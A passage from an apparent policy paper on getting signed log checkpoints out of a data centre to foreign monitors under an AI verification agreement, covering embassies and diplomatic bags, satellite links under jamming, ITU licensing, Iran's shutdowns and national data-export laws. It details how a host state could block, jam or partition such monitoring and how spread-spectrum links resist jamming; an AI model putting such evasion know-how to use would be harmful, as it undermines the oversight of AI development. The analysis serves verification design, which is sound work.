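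The shutdown may have increased air pollution. Satellite readings of pollution in 46 cities rose by 24–33% over the following months, then partly fell back. The researchers equate the rise to about 4% more PM2.5. NPR's *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (2026) notes that the study does not show why it happened. Whatever the cause, at least two parties to an AI agreement should receive the checkpoints through their own embassies and pay for the links separately, so that one government's budget cuts do not end the monitoring.

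The case is an encouraging sign that an embassy can send a number out of the host country. But the Americans could measure the air from embassy grounds, an advantage that a monitoring side would lack because its logging device has to be in the data centre.

### From the data centre to the embassy

In the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a standing link between a sensitive military site and an embassy. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The treaty's inspection protocol, available from the Federation of American Scientists, required the host to provide at least two telephone lines there and, where necessary, a high-frequency radio that could reach the inspectors' embassy directly. The inspecting side paid for the lines and radio and could use devices to authenticate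 its data. However, the host supplied the lines, and its escorts decided where the inspectors could travel.

Suppose the data centre is 1,000 kilometres from the capital. These are rough estimates for getting one checkpoint to the embassy, with the shorter time for an Ed25519 signature and the longer one for ML-DSA-44:

| Method | Time | Capacity | Easiest way for the host to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
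| Courier with a write-once disc | Half a day | 25 gigabytes per trip | Refuse a travel permit |
| Telephone, read aloud | 3 to 77 minutes | 32 bytes per minute | Cut the call |
| High-frequency radio at 300 bits per second | 6 to 90 seconds | 135 kilobytes per hour | Refuse a frequency |
| Leased line at 64 kilobits per second | Under half a second | 29 megabytes per hour | Disconnect the line |

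The telephone estimate assumes the inspector reads out the log size, root hash and signature in compact form, at 64 characters a minute. Reading the signature as well as the hash takes longer, but the embassy can then check it against the device's public key and reject a false checkpoint from a host imitating her voice. With ML-DSA-44 she would have to read 4,920 characters, so she would need a modem or a courier.

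The leased line is by far the best option on an ordinary day. It is also the easiest for the host to cut without obviously violating the Convention, since the host can blame a cable fault. The courier is slow, but the host can stop her only by turning her back, which is harder to pass off as an accident. A sensible arrangement would send checkpoints over the line every hour and send a courier whenever the line had been silent for, say, six hours.

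Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations may not protect checkpoints sent through the embassy's link or diplomatic bag. It covers the embassy's own communications, and a host state could argue that a checkpoint still on its way from the data centre is not yet one of them. The article may also not protect a courier who is an inspector without diplomatic status. The agreement should therefore treat a checkpoint as the embassy's official correspondence from the moment the device signs it.

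The signing key has to stay in the data centre. If it were kept in the embassy, where the host's police cannot go, the device would have to send unsigned entries across 1,000 kilometres of the host's cable, and the host could replace them on the way.

### From the embassy to the capital

The main benefit of the embassy route is that the host cannot single out the checkpoint once it is inside the embassy, even when the embassy's traffic runs through the host's own carriers. The embassy encrypts its traffic and can put the 208-byte checkpoint into any message it sends home. To stop the checkpoint, the host would have to cut off all the embassy's communications, which would openly breach Article 27 and invite the same treatment of its own embassy.

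If the host did cut everything, the embassy could use the bag. Suppose one leaves every week and takes two days to arrive. A checkpoint would then take between two and nine days to reach the capital. If a courier also has to bring it from the data centre once a day, the worst case is about ten and a half days:

1 day (waiting for the courier) + ½ day (journey) + 7 days (waiting for the bag) + 2 days (journey) = 10½ days

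A secret 60-day training run would be less than a fifth finished by then, compared with half finished under monthly inspections. One disc per bag is enough, because the newest checkpoint covers all the earlier ones.

The bag could carry much more than checkpoints. If the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues hashed packets in groups of 100, a large data centre would produce about 38 terabytes of hashes a week, which would fit on two hard drives. The monitoring side would hold the individual hashes, so an operator could no longer destroy them along with the traffic. But every week the host would have to check that the two drives held only hashes, and then let them out of the building.

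Bags travel in both directions, so the embassy can also bring cosigned checkpoints into the country and give them to an inspector on paper. If the bag changes planes in another country, the Convention requires that country to protect it too. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts treaties, repeated that duty in its later draft rules on couriers and bags.

If the device sends the noon checkpoint to five embassies in the same capital, their staff can meet and compare the root hashes in person. This would expose a host that sent different logs to different embassies. To hide such a partition attack, the host would have to keep the diplomats from meeting. The comparison would not expose a false log sent to all five embassies.

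### Spies, expulsions and states without an embassy

Governments generally assume that some of the foreign diplomats they host are spies. A host could reasonably object to a permanent line from its best data centre to a rival's embassy, or to a diplomat who visits the machine room every day.

The fixed format and the host's review remove most of the objection to the line. The host can see everything that leaves the data centre for the embassy, so it does not need to see inside the bag. The diplomat does not need to visit. Anyone can carry the checkpoint as long as the host does not have the signing key, so the host's own messenger could deliver a disc to the embassy gate every morning. The host alone would then be responsible for late deliveries. Inspectors would still have to examine the device itself, but they could do so on their ordinary visits.

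Expulsion is harder to guard against. A host may expel any diplomat without giving a reason and may limit the size of an embassy. The monitoring side can train several people to handle checkpoints, but a determined host can expel them all or break off relations. Law offers little protection in the worst cases. Iran allowed American embassy staff in Tehran to be detained for more than a year from 1979 and, as Denza notes, made no serious attempt to justify this legally before the International Court of Justice.

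When an embassy closes, a third country can look after the sender's interests as a protecting power, as Switzerland has done for the United States in Iran since 1980. The protecting power has its own embassy and bag, and it could forward checkpoints without being able to forge them. But the host must accept the protecting power, and negotiating this during a crisis could take weeks. The parties should choose protecting powers when they sign the agreement and have each host accept them in advance. They could also include forwarding checkpoints in the protecting power's duties, since it might otherwise decline a task that could damage its relations with the host.

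Smaller parties may have no embassy in the host state. The Convention allows several states to share an ambassador, or one state to represent another, if the host does not object. A small state may not need either arrangement, because any party can forward it a signed checkpoint. If it asks two parties that distrust each other, it will probably learn when one of them is withholding something.

### What a data embassy could add

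Estonia keeps copies of important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg so that its government can keep working if an attack disables the computers at home. Under a 2017 agreement between the two countries, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the rooms without Estonia's permission. Because this "data embassy" is not a diplomatic mission, the two governments wrote a separate treaty to protect it.

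The monitoring side could ask for the same status for the room containing the logging device. The INF protocol is a better precedent than Estonia's arrangement with Luxembourg because it was between adversaries, whereas Luxembourg is a friendly state with no reason to interfere. The protocol gave resident inspectors' offices and living quarters the protection that the Vienna Convention gives to diplomats' homes. This status would make it illegal for the host's police to open the device, but it would not guarantee power or a network connection.

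A data embassy would be more useful to the host. The host could keep one copy of its log at home and the second in a neutral country, to avoid losing both in a war, as may have happened to Iran's recordings. Neither the neutral government nor the monitoring side could legally enter the room holding the second copy without the host's consent, and the host's secrets would legally remain its own. The host could still refuse to open the room when challenged. To prevent it from quietly erasing the copy, the parties could require write-once storage and a second lock whose key the neutral government keeps.

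## Satellite links under jamming and licensing

A satellite terminal on the data centre's roof could send checkpoints abroad without using the host state's roads or cables. The host could still interfere, because it licenses radio transmitters on its territory and controls the building. It could also try to jam the signal. In 2026, Iran twice cut almost the whole country off from the internet, and many Starlink users reported jamming during the first shutdown.

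### From the roof to the satellite

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, uses terminals with a flat antenna about half a metre across. Each terminal works out its position, normally with GPS, and aims a narrow radio beam, the uplink, at a satellite about 550 kilometres up. The satellite relays the data to a ground station, which can be in another country, and sends replies to the terminal over the downlink, which uses other frequencies.

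A host state can interfere with a satellite link in three ways. It can refuse a licence, which makes the terminal illegal. It can seize the terminal or shield it with metal. Or it can jam the signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so that the receiver can't pick out the message. A van parked in the same street can jam the downlink much more easily than the uplink, because the noise only has to reach the terminal and not the satellite.

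Starlink has no licence in Iran. Owning a terminal is punishable by six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten by up to ten years (Euronews, 2026).

### Iran's two shutdowns

The first shutdown began on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests. Traffic from Iran fell by nearly 90% in half an hour and was effectively zero by 18:45 UTC, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown*. The second began with the American and Israeli attacks on 28 February. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) puts connectivity at about 4% of its usual level that day and 1% the next day.

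*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) counted the Iranian computers that answered daily scans by the company Censys, normally about 935,000.

| | First shutdown | Second shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8–25 January | 1 March–26 May |
| Computers visible at the low point | About 19,000 (2%) | About 10,000 (1%) |

Aceto and colleagues date the end of the first shutdown to 18 January, when some traffic briefly returned. Traffic recovered to only about a quarter of its earlier level, and most people could reach only services on an approved list.

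A single state company runs Iran's main international gateway. During the shutdown, it discarded traffic there but left 80–88% of the country's address blocks announced, so Iran would still have seemed online to anyone who looked only at routing announcements. Parts of the state's own network stayed reachable throughout. A host state with a gateway like this could let one logging device's messages through during a national shutdown, and an AI agreement should require the state to do so.

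Signs that a connection is back can also mislead the monitoring side. After each shutdown, the number of visible computers rose to 3.6 times the normal level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of the extra three million did not exist. Equipment at the gateway was replying for them, even for addresses that no computer can have. An ordinary test message to a data centre could get the same kind of false reply. Requiring the device to sign a random number would expose the false reply.

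### How well Starlink worked

The available figures on jamming are for packet loss, the share of data packets that never arrive, and come mainly from users in Iran. Nobody seems to have published measurements of the jamming signal itself.

| Period | Packet loss | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 January | 80% | Anonymous users, relayed by Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group |
| "During the crackdown" | 30–80% | A technology analyst's article on Substack |
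| From the night of 11 January | 10–40% in affected areas | Research by Filterwatch |

Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traces the 80% figure to a 10 January interview with Rashidi. The analyst's range appears in an article by Filterwatch (2026), a digital rights project that is itself part of the Miaan Group, so these are not three independent sources. The lowest figures are from Filterwatch's *Starlink’s Resilience Despite Interference While Iran Moves Toward a Sustainable Isolation*, which also reports that interference varied by hour and neighbourhood. Most reports came from Tehran, and some areas had no trouble. That pattern fits mobile jammers near the users better than an attack on the satellites. The news site Al Manassa adds that GPS jamming kept terminals from locking onto satellites.

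There do not seem to be comparable figures for the 86-day wartime shutdown.

In October, the head of Iran's National Cyberspace Centre said that the January operation against Starlink had been completely successful, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). But in the summer, Iran's diplomats had complained again that Starlink terminals were operating all over the country. The authorities have since promised to continue the crackdown (Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’* (2026)).

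Packet loss of 80% ruins a video call, but a checkpoint could survive it. Filterwatch notes that short messages can still get through if the sender keeps repeating them. A 208-byte checkpoint fits into one packet. If each copy has an independent 80% chance of being lost, the chance that at least one of *n* copies arrives is

1 − 0.8^*n*

which passes 99% at 21 copies. At 40% loss, six copies are enough. A device that sent one copy a minute would therefore almost always get an hourly checkpoint out. Real jamming comes in bursts, so copies sent close together would often fail together, and none would get through if the terminal lost the satellite for the whole hour.

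### Iran's complaint about unlicensed terminals

Iran complained about Starlink to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Under ITU rules, a transmitter needs a licence from the government of the country where it operates. The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records how its Radio Regulations Board has handled the complaint since March 2023.

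Norway is responsible for the case because it registered the satellite system with the ITU, and the United States is also involved. Both argued that checking the location of every terminal was impractical. The Board was not persuaded, because Starlink had been showing users in Iran a warning in English and Persian and so evidently knew where they were. Starlink had also disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area. Iran said that finding the terminals itself was nearly impossible because they were small, portable and spread over a vast, mountainous country. The Board concluded that the operator had to act even if Iran could not find them.

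In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had broken the rules, but concluded that the Board had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a penalty. The United States objected that the Board was exceeding its mandate. Iran asked again for a suspension, and the Board gave the same answer in July, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). By then neither Norway nor the United States was replying. The Board will report the problem to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, in October 2027. Meanwhile Iran summoned Norway's envoy, according to Press TV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026).

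Iran won the legal argument but gained almost nothing from it. Other states have been more successful. The space journalist Peter de Selding reported in January that Uganda got its illegal terminals switched off within 24 hours.

Under the ruling, the monitoring side of an AI agreement has no legal way to use a terminal that the host has not licensed. A licence that the host can withdraw offers little more protection, because on the Board's reading the satellite operator would have to switch the terminal off once the host withdrew the licence and complained. The agreement should therefore grant the licence itself and let the host revoke it only with the other parties' consent.

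Who owns the satellites also matters. Starlink is American, so if the data centre were in the United States, the host state could pressure the operator directly. A terminal that can use two operators based in rival countries would be harder to cut off.

### Terminals that the host has approved

The test-ban organization has long experience of seeking permission for its satellite links. In April 2017 it wrote to the telecommunications regulators of all the treaty's signatories about its current network, authorising its contractor, Hughes Network Systems, to handle licensing with them. The letter is attached to CTBTO's *Exhibit A* (2017), part of a series of applications for 2.4-metre antennas in American island territories. Four of the applications are for an identical back-up antenna beside the first. Even a treaty body with friendly hosts had to satisfy each country's regulator separately,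 so one reluctant regulator could delay the first checkpoint under an AI agreement for months.

The organization's inspection teams, who would search for signs of a nuclear explosion on the ground, are meant to bring their communications with them. Mironiuc, in *On-Site Inspection Communications System*, describes equipment that works without any local infrastructure:

- a broadband satellite link, perhaps Starlink or its competitor OneWeb, for data;
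- several kinds of radio for contact within a search area of up to 1,000 square kilometres;
- Iridium satellite phones as a back-up.

The whole system has to be working within six days. It proved reliable in exercises in Austria in 2023 and Hungary in 2024, where combining several methods gave effective redundancy. But neither country had any reason to interfere, and no real inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force. A similar kit would suit inspectors at a data centre whose fixed link had failed, as long as the host let it through customs.

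### Why a slow message is hard to jam

Repeating a packet helps when a link works some of the time. A terminal designed for checkpoints could also send data so slowly that a jammer would have trouble drowning out the signal.

A checkpoint is about 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits. Sending it at 10 bits per second takes 160 seconds, which is fast enough for an hourly message. The terminal can spread those bits over a wide band of frequencies, say 10 megahertz, a technique called spread spectrum.

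The terminal and the satellite share a secret sequence of plus and minus ones. The terminal sends ten million of these a second, a million for each bit of the checkpoint. For a 1, it sends that bit's part of the sequence unchanged, and for a 0 it reverses every sign. The satellite multiplies what it receives by the same sequence and adds up the million results. The terminal's contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to a million units. A jammer that does not know the sequence contributes pluses and minuses at random, which mostly cancel. If its signal arrives as strong as the terminal's, about 1,000 units remain, the square root of a million.

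The signal has gained a factor of 1,000 in amplitude, and so a factor of a million in power. Engineers call this the processing gain:

processing gain = bandwidth ÷ data rate = 10,000,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000,000

They usually express it in decibels, where every 10 decibels stands for a factor of ten. A factor of a million is 60 decibels.

Suppose the satellite can read a bit correctly if, after this adding up, the signal is ten times as powerful as what is left of the jamming. A band of 10 megahertz then gives the following choices:

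| Data rate | Time to send 200 bytes | Processing gain | Strongest jamming the receiver can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 0.16 milliseconds | 0 decibels | One-tenth of the signal's power |
| 10 kilobits per second | 0.16 seconds | 30 decibels | 100 times the signal's power |
| 100 bits per second | 16 seconds | 50 decibels | 10,000 times |
| 10 bits per second | 160 seconds | 60 decibels | 100,000 times |

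Broadband is in the top row because its users need the whole band for data. A checkpoint is so small that its sender can give up nearly all of broadband's speed in exchange for resistance to jamming.

The 3,360-byte checkpoint with a quantum-resistant signature would take 45 minutes to send at the lowest rate, which only just fits into the hour. A satellite in low orbit is in good view for only a few minutes at a time, which is long enough for the short version. The long one would need several satellites in turn, or a geostationary satellite, which stays above the same point on the equator. Commercial broadband satellites are not built for such slow signals, so the parties would have to either pay an operator to add the service or use a different kind of satellite.

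### A jammer close by, a metal roof and a cut cable

A gain of 60 decibels makes jamming harder but still possible. A jammer on the ground is about as far from the satellite as the terminal is. If the terminal transmits at two watts and both use equally good antennas, the jammer needs 200 kilowatts. A dish ten times as wide would concentrate the jammer's beam about 100 times as much, reducing the power needed to two kilowatts, which any state could afford. The dish would have to track each satellite as it passed, and it would probably disturb other users of the same frequencies, so the operator would notice.

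The downlink is more exposed. A jammer one kilometre from the terminal is 550 times closer than the satellite. Power falls with the square of the distance, so if both send equally strong signals towards the terminal, the jammer's arrives about 300,000 times as strong and even the slowest rate in the table fails. An antenna that points at the sky and is, for example, 1,000 times less sensitive towards the horizon would prevent that failure at that distance. A jammer less than about 55 metres away would still block the link, and at a data centre the host can put a jammer on the same roof as the terminal.

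GPS jamming is a smaller problem for a treaty terminal than it was for Starlink users in Iran. The terminal never moves, so its installers can program in its position and give it a good clock.

The host state can block the signal without any electronics by putting a metal enclosure around the antenna. A well-built enclosure can weaken a signal by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, which is far more than the processing gain can make up. The host can also cut the cable between the logging device and its antenna or switch off the power. Starlink users in Iran were protected because the authorities could not find most of them, but the host state knows exactly where the treaty terminal is.

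Seals on the antenna and its cable would at least show an inspector that somebody had tampered with them. The logging device could also record the noise level at the antenna every hour. When a checkpoint got through, the log would show whether the device had been jammed or had lost its antenna. The host could still call the noise an accident, but it would have to explain a strong transmission at its own data centre.

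Spread spectrum resists jamming only while its sequence is secret, because a jammer that knows the sequence can imitate the signal. This secrecy conflicts with the host's right to review outgoing messages. Without the sequence, the host cannot tell whether the terminal is sending a checkpoint or something else, and a second message on a different sequence could hide in the noise. Simmons faced a similar conflict when he considered withholding the seismic station's key until its message had arrived. The host could review the checkpoint before it reached the transmitter and record the radio signal. The monitoring side would then reveal each sequence an hour later so that the host could check its recording. This would expose a leak only after it had happened, so the host would also want to inspect the transmitter before installation.

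### Getting cosignatures back in

When a satellite broadcasts cosignatures into the country, the receiver is on the ground instead of in orbit. It may be within metres of a jammer, while the satellite's signal has weakened over 550 kilometres or more. Being able to send checkpoints out is therefore weak evidence that anything can get back in.

Message size is another drawback. At 10 bits per second, a checkpoint with three Ed25519 cosignatures takes eight minutes to send. One with seven quantum-resistant cosignatures takes almost six hours, so the satellite could send only a few a day. That would be enough for the on-site comparison, because each checkpoint covers all the earlier entries.

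A broadcast is easier in other ways. The ITU rule that Iran relied on covers only transmitters, so receivers need no licence under it, though national law may require one. A receiver, such as one used for the Bitcoin blocks that Blockstream broadcasts, gives off no signal to track and can be anywhere in the satellite's beam. An inspector could receive the cosigned checkpoint in a hotel 100 kilometres away and bring it to the data centre on paper. To stop her, the host would have to jam the broadcast everywhere she might go, whereas it can stop outgoing checkpoints at a single roof. The host could also transmit a false broadcast, but it could not forge the cosignatures, and their timestamps would show if it had sent an old checkpoint.

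If no incoming messages reach the device, it can keep sending checkpoints, along with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the monitoring side confirmed. For a year-old log, the checkpoint and proof together take about nine minutes to send at 10 bits per second.

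## Data-export laws and whether they cover a checkpoint

A host state can also stop checkpoints by law, without interfering with the network. If data may leave the country only with official approval, the data centre's staff will hold back the checkpoints, because sending one could bring a fine or a prison sentence. Two disputes over Chinese data, one about ship positions and one about audit papers, show how much the effect of such a law depends on what officials want and what companies fear.

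### Ships that vanished from foreign screens

Large ships continuously broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions. Coastal receivers pick up the signals, and tracking companies sell the data to banks, traders and port planners.

In late October 2021, foreign companies began to lose ship-location signals from China's coastal receivers. Reuters' *Off the grid* cites an estimate by the data firm VesselsValue of a 90% drop between 28 October and 15 November, and two other sources who put the drop at up to 45%. *Shipping location data blocked by China citing national security concerns*, China Economic Review's summary of a Financial Times report, gives a fall from more than 15 million signals a day to just over one million.

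Two new Chinese laws may have caused the drop. The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September and the Personal Information Protection Law on 1 November. An employee of Elane, a Beijing company with an AIS platform, told Reuters that the company had stopped all dealings with foreigners in October. But neither law mentions ship signals, so 9DASHLINE's *Maritime monitoring* says it is unclear whether they directly caused the drop. Veson's *Benefits of dynamic AIS for maritime data in times of uncertainty* attributes the drop to caution, saying that several Chinese operators stopped transmitting until they understood the rules because they might face penalties.

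Chinese authorities may also have issued an unpublished instruction. On 1 November, Chinese state media warned that intelligence extracted from the signals endangered the country's economic security. An official in Guangdong told Reuters that Beijing set the AIS rules, and nobody at the Beijing office answered the telephone. The public evidence is about equally consistent with companies acting out of nervousness and with companies following an unpublished order.

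The ships never stopped broadcasting, so other receivers could still pick up their signals. Satellites alone were a poor substitute for coastal receivers. A coastal receiver picks up a ship's signal every 30 to 45 seconds, but a satellite passes over only about every 90 minutes, according to FreightWaves' *Latest supply chain challenge*. The Maritime Executive's *New Data Law Cuts Off Access to Chinese AIS Tracking* (2021) adds that satellites have trouble separating the signals of hundreds of ships in a crowded harbour.

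Services that combined several kinds of receiver lost little coverage. Veson's tracking platform, Oceanbolt, went from detecting about 2,200 large ships an hour to about 2,000. Kpler (2021), which also used satellites and receivers on other ships, found no marked decline in the number of positions per ship per day. These figures can be consistent with a 90% loss of coastal signals, because a service needs only one signal an hour to count a ship.

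The blackout was temporary. A data centre's checkpoints would be easier to cut off, because they come from one device and foreign receivers can't pick them up unless the host allows a transmitter. The operator's lawyers would also be in the same position as Elane's. If no rule mentioned checkpoints, the company's safest course would be to send nothing and wait for instructions, and the host government could truthfully say it had never ordered a block.

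### Audit papers under threat of delisting

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read the auditors' work papers, which contain the evidence behind a company's accounts. For years, China kept inspectors from reading its firms' papers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes 2009 Chinese rules that limited access on national security grounds and a 2016 pilot inspection programme that ended in an impasse.

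Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers first, and would give access only under a cooperation agreement. Flook (2021) reports in *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* that the board had dealt with similar laws elsewhere by making agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. It could not reach an agreement with China that both sides would finalise and carry out.

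In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The board formally found in December 2021 that it lacked adequate access. More than 160 companies faced a possible ban in 2024, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022).

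On 26 August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's finance ministry and its securities regulator. The two governments did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, and the Congressional Research Service found that they described it differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audits to inspect | PCAOB decides alone | The two sides communicate thoroughly about plans |
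| Documents | Complete and unredacted, with some for viewing only | Chinese authorities obtain them and hand them over |
| Interviews | Direct access to all staff | Chinese authorities take part |
| Sending information abroad | No restriction | Chinese data laws apply |

CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the agreement also covered some Hong Kong firms that stored their papers on the mainland.

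More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers, selecting kinds that China had previously withheld, such as audits of large state-owned companies. The PCAOB (2022) reports in its fact sheet that the Chinese authorities redacted nothing and met both deadlines for handing over documents. On 15 December, the board withdrew its 2021 finding.

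The board was judging the success of its own negotiations, so later events are a useful check. The PCAOB's *All International Updates* records the first published inspection reports in May 2023 and $7.9 million in fines against three China-based firms and four individuals that November. A regulator with only token access would have struggled to produce those results. However, two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A host state might similarly try to withdraw its most sensitive data centres from an AI agreement.

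The arrangement still works, but US officials are watching it more closely. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met regulators in Beijing. It was the first trip to mainland China by a head of the board since the agreement took effect, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 deal.

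China's Data Security Law was in force both when the PCAOB declared its access inadequate and when it later declared that access complete. The law had not changed, but the consequences of refusing had become more serious. The Congressional Research Service thinks the delisting threat probably prompted the agreement. An AI agreement would need comparable pressure and a different method of delivery. An audit could work with documents handed over in two batches over nine weeks, but hourly checkpoints need advance permission for the whole series.

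### What the laws would probably cover

Researchers studying how to verify AI agreements have paid little attention to data-export laws. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals but explicitly leaves out legal and sovereignty frictions. None of the main data laws in China, the United States, the European Union or Russia mentions checkpoints, so the answers below are inferences from the laws' wording. The answers assume a civilian data centre and log entries that each contain a secret random number.

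| Host | Root hash | Log size | Timestamp | Log entries | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Probably free to leave, except to a foreign enforcement body | The same, unless it reveals activity | The same as log size | Probably restricted | Cyberspace regulator, ministries and secrecy authorities |
| United States | Outside the 2025 data rule | Outside it | Outside it | Restricted if they contain bulk personal data, controlled technology or secrets | Justice and Commerce Departments, and officials with power to classify |
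| European Union | Probably not personal data abroad | Rarely personal data | Rarely personal data | Personal data if they identify staff or customers | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Russia | Probably not personal data, but secrecy law leaves room to object | The same, with more room if it reveals activity | The same as log size | Probably restricted | Communications regulator, secrecy authorities and security service |

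At a military data centre, any of the four governments could classify the whole checkpoint, including the name on its first line.

### China: the recipient matters as much as the data

The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so it covers a root hash written on an inspector's sheet of paper as well as one sent over a cable. Article 36 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval, with no exception for small or harmless data. If a violation has serious consequences, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan and the person responsible up to 500,000.

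It is unclear whether the monitoring side would count as such a body. An international agency that only collects evidence probably would not. An American agency that could use the same evidence to impose sanctions might, in which case even the bare hash would need approval. Article 36 requires the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, so an AI agreement could supply the legal basis for approving them. The agreement should name the authority that gives approval, because no Chinese body now has that job for AI monitoring.

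The law also restricts exports of "important data". Regulations in force since January 2025 define this as data from certain fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Ministries and regional governments list which data counts as important. Under the cross-border rules of March 2024, a company need not declare data as important unless the authorities have told the company it is important or published a list that includes it, so a company could probably export a checkpoint without an assessment today. A ministry could change that by adding AI computing records to a list.

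The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would then have to assess the export. It has 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide after accepting an application, and can take longer over complicated ones. A secret 60-day training run could finish in that time. An approval lasts three years, though, so the operator could cover all the checkpoints with one application.

China's state secrets law is a separate obstacle. The 2024 revision requires government bodies to guard against leaks from combining data and to protect data that becomes secret only when combined. Officials could therefore let the first thousand checkpoints leave and still object to the series as a whole. The secrecy authorities settle doubtful cases themselves, so the monitoring side would have little chance of contesting their decision in China.

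### The United States: a narrow rule and older secrecy powers

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data, in force since April 2025, restricts transactions that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to Americans' sensitive data. It covers six kinds of personal data, including health records, fingerprints and precise locations, as well as some government-related data. The amounts that count as "bulk" range from the genomes of more than 100 people to the basic identifiers of more than 100,000.

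A root hash, a log size and a timestamp fall outside the personal-data categories because they do not relate to an individual. Log entries that recorded only what the chips were doing would normally be exempt too. But an operator that logged customers' account numbers and internet addresses could reach the threshold for identifiers, and the rule would apply even if that data were encrypted or anonymised.

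The rule is also a weak basis for objecting to monitoring because it targets commercial dealings, such as selling data or hiring a foreign vendor, and exempts transactions that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises. A binding AI agreement should qualify, although the Justice Department would be the first to interpret the exemption.

Export controls and classification would probably cause more trouble. If an entry described how a company had configured its chips for training, the Commerce Department might treat it as controlled technology. The American order on classified information, like the Chinese law, allows officials to classify a compilation even if its separate parts are not secret. That power would be more useful than the 2025 rule to a host government that wanted to object to the checkpoints.

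### The European Union: when a hash is personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information about a person who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Chip temperatures and training times are not normally personal data, but the name of the technician who opened a cabinet is.

Hashing that name does not necessarily make it anonymous, because anyone with a staff list can hash each name and look for a match. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, therefore treats hashes of personal data with caution. In blockchain guidelines issued for consultation in April 2025, it recommends keeping the data itself off the chain and using a secret key or random value in the hash.

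That September, the Court of Justice gave more weight to the recipient's position in *EDPS v SRB*, ruling that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte. Each commenter's name had been replaced with a code that only the agency could link to a person. Under the ruling, such comments are personal data for a recipient like Deloitte if it could realistically identify the commenters.

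Suppose a log entry names a technician and includes a 32-byte random number that never leaves the data centre. An observer abroad who receives only the root hash cannot test guessed names against it, so the hash is probably not personal data in the observer's hands. This is an inference from the ruling, which did not concern root hashes. The entry remains personal data for the operator, who still holds the name and the random number. The agency had a duty to inform people about the recipients of their data, and the Court judged that duty from the agency's own point of view, so an operator should tell its technicians about the monitoring.

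Log size and timing could also identify someone in unusual cases. If only one technician works at night and the device adds an entry whenever a cabinet opens, her employer can tell from the log's growth how often she opened one. Operators can avoid most of these problems by leaving names out of the log and identifying staff by role. This would also avoid a conflict between the GDPR's right to erasure and a log that nobody may erase.

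EU law has an equivalent of China's Article 36. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though there may be other legal grounds for a transfer. The EU's Data Act has a similar provision for non-personal data held by cloud companies, with exceptions for some orders that meet certain conditions. A European host could cite either law to refuse an order, and in both cases an AI agreement would be part of the remedy. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security, so a government could still classify a log that raised no data protection problem.

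### Russia: clear rules for names, vague ones for secrets

Since 2015, Russian law has required companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia, and an amendment tightened this requirement in July 2025. A company may later transfer the data abroad if it notifies Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, which can prohibit or restrict the transfer. These rules should not affect a checkpoint, since a recipient could not extract any citizen's data from it.

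The secrecy rules are harder to predict. The state secrets law covers broad categories of military, economic and scientific information, and designated officials decide what to classify. Sending secrets to another state requires a government decision, after a commission on state secrets has given its opinion. Under the criminal code, even passing on information that is not secret can be espionage if a foreign intelligence service asked for it and means to use it against Russia's security. A technician who read 64 characters over the telephone to a foreign embassy would run a serious risk, even if the characters were harmless.

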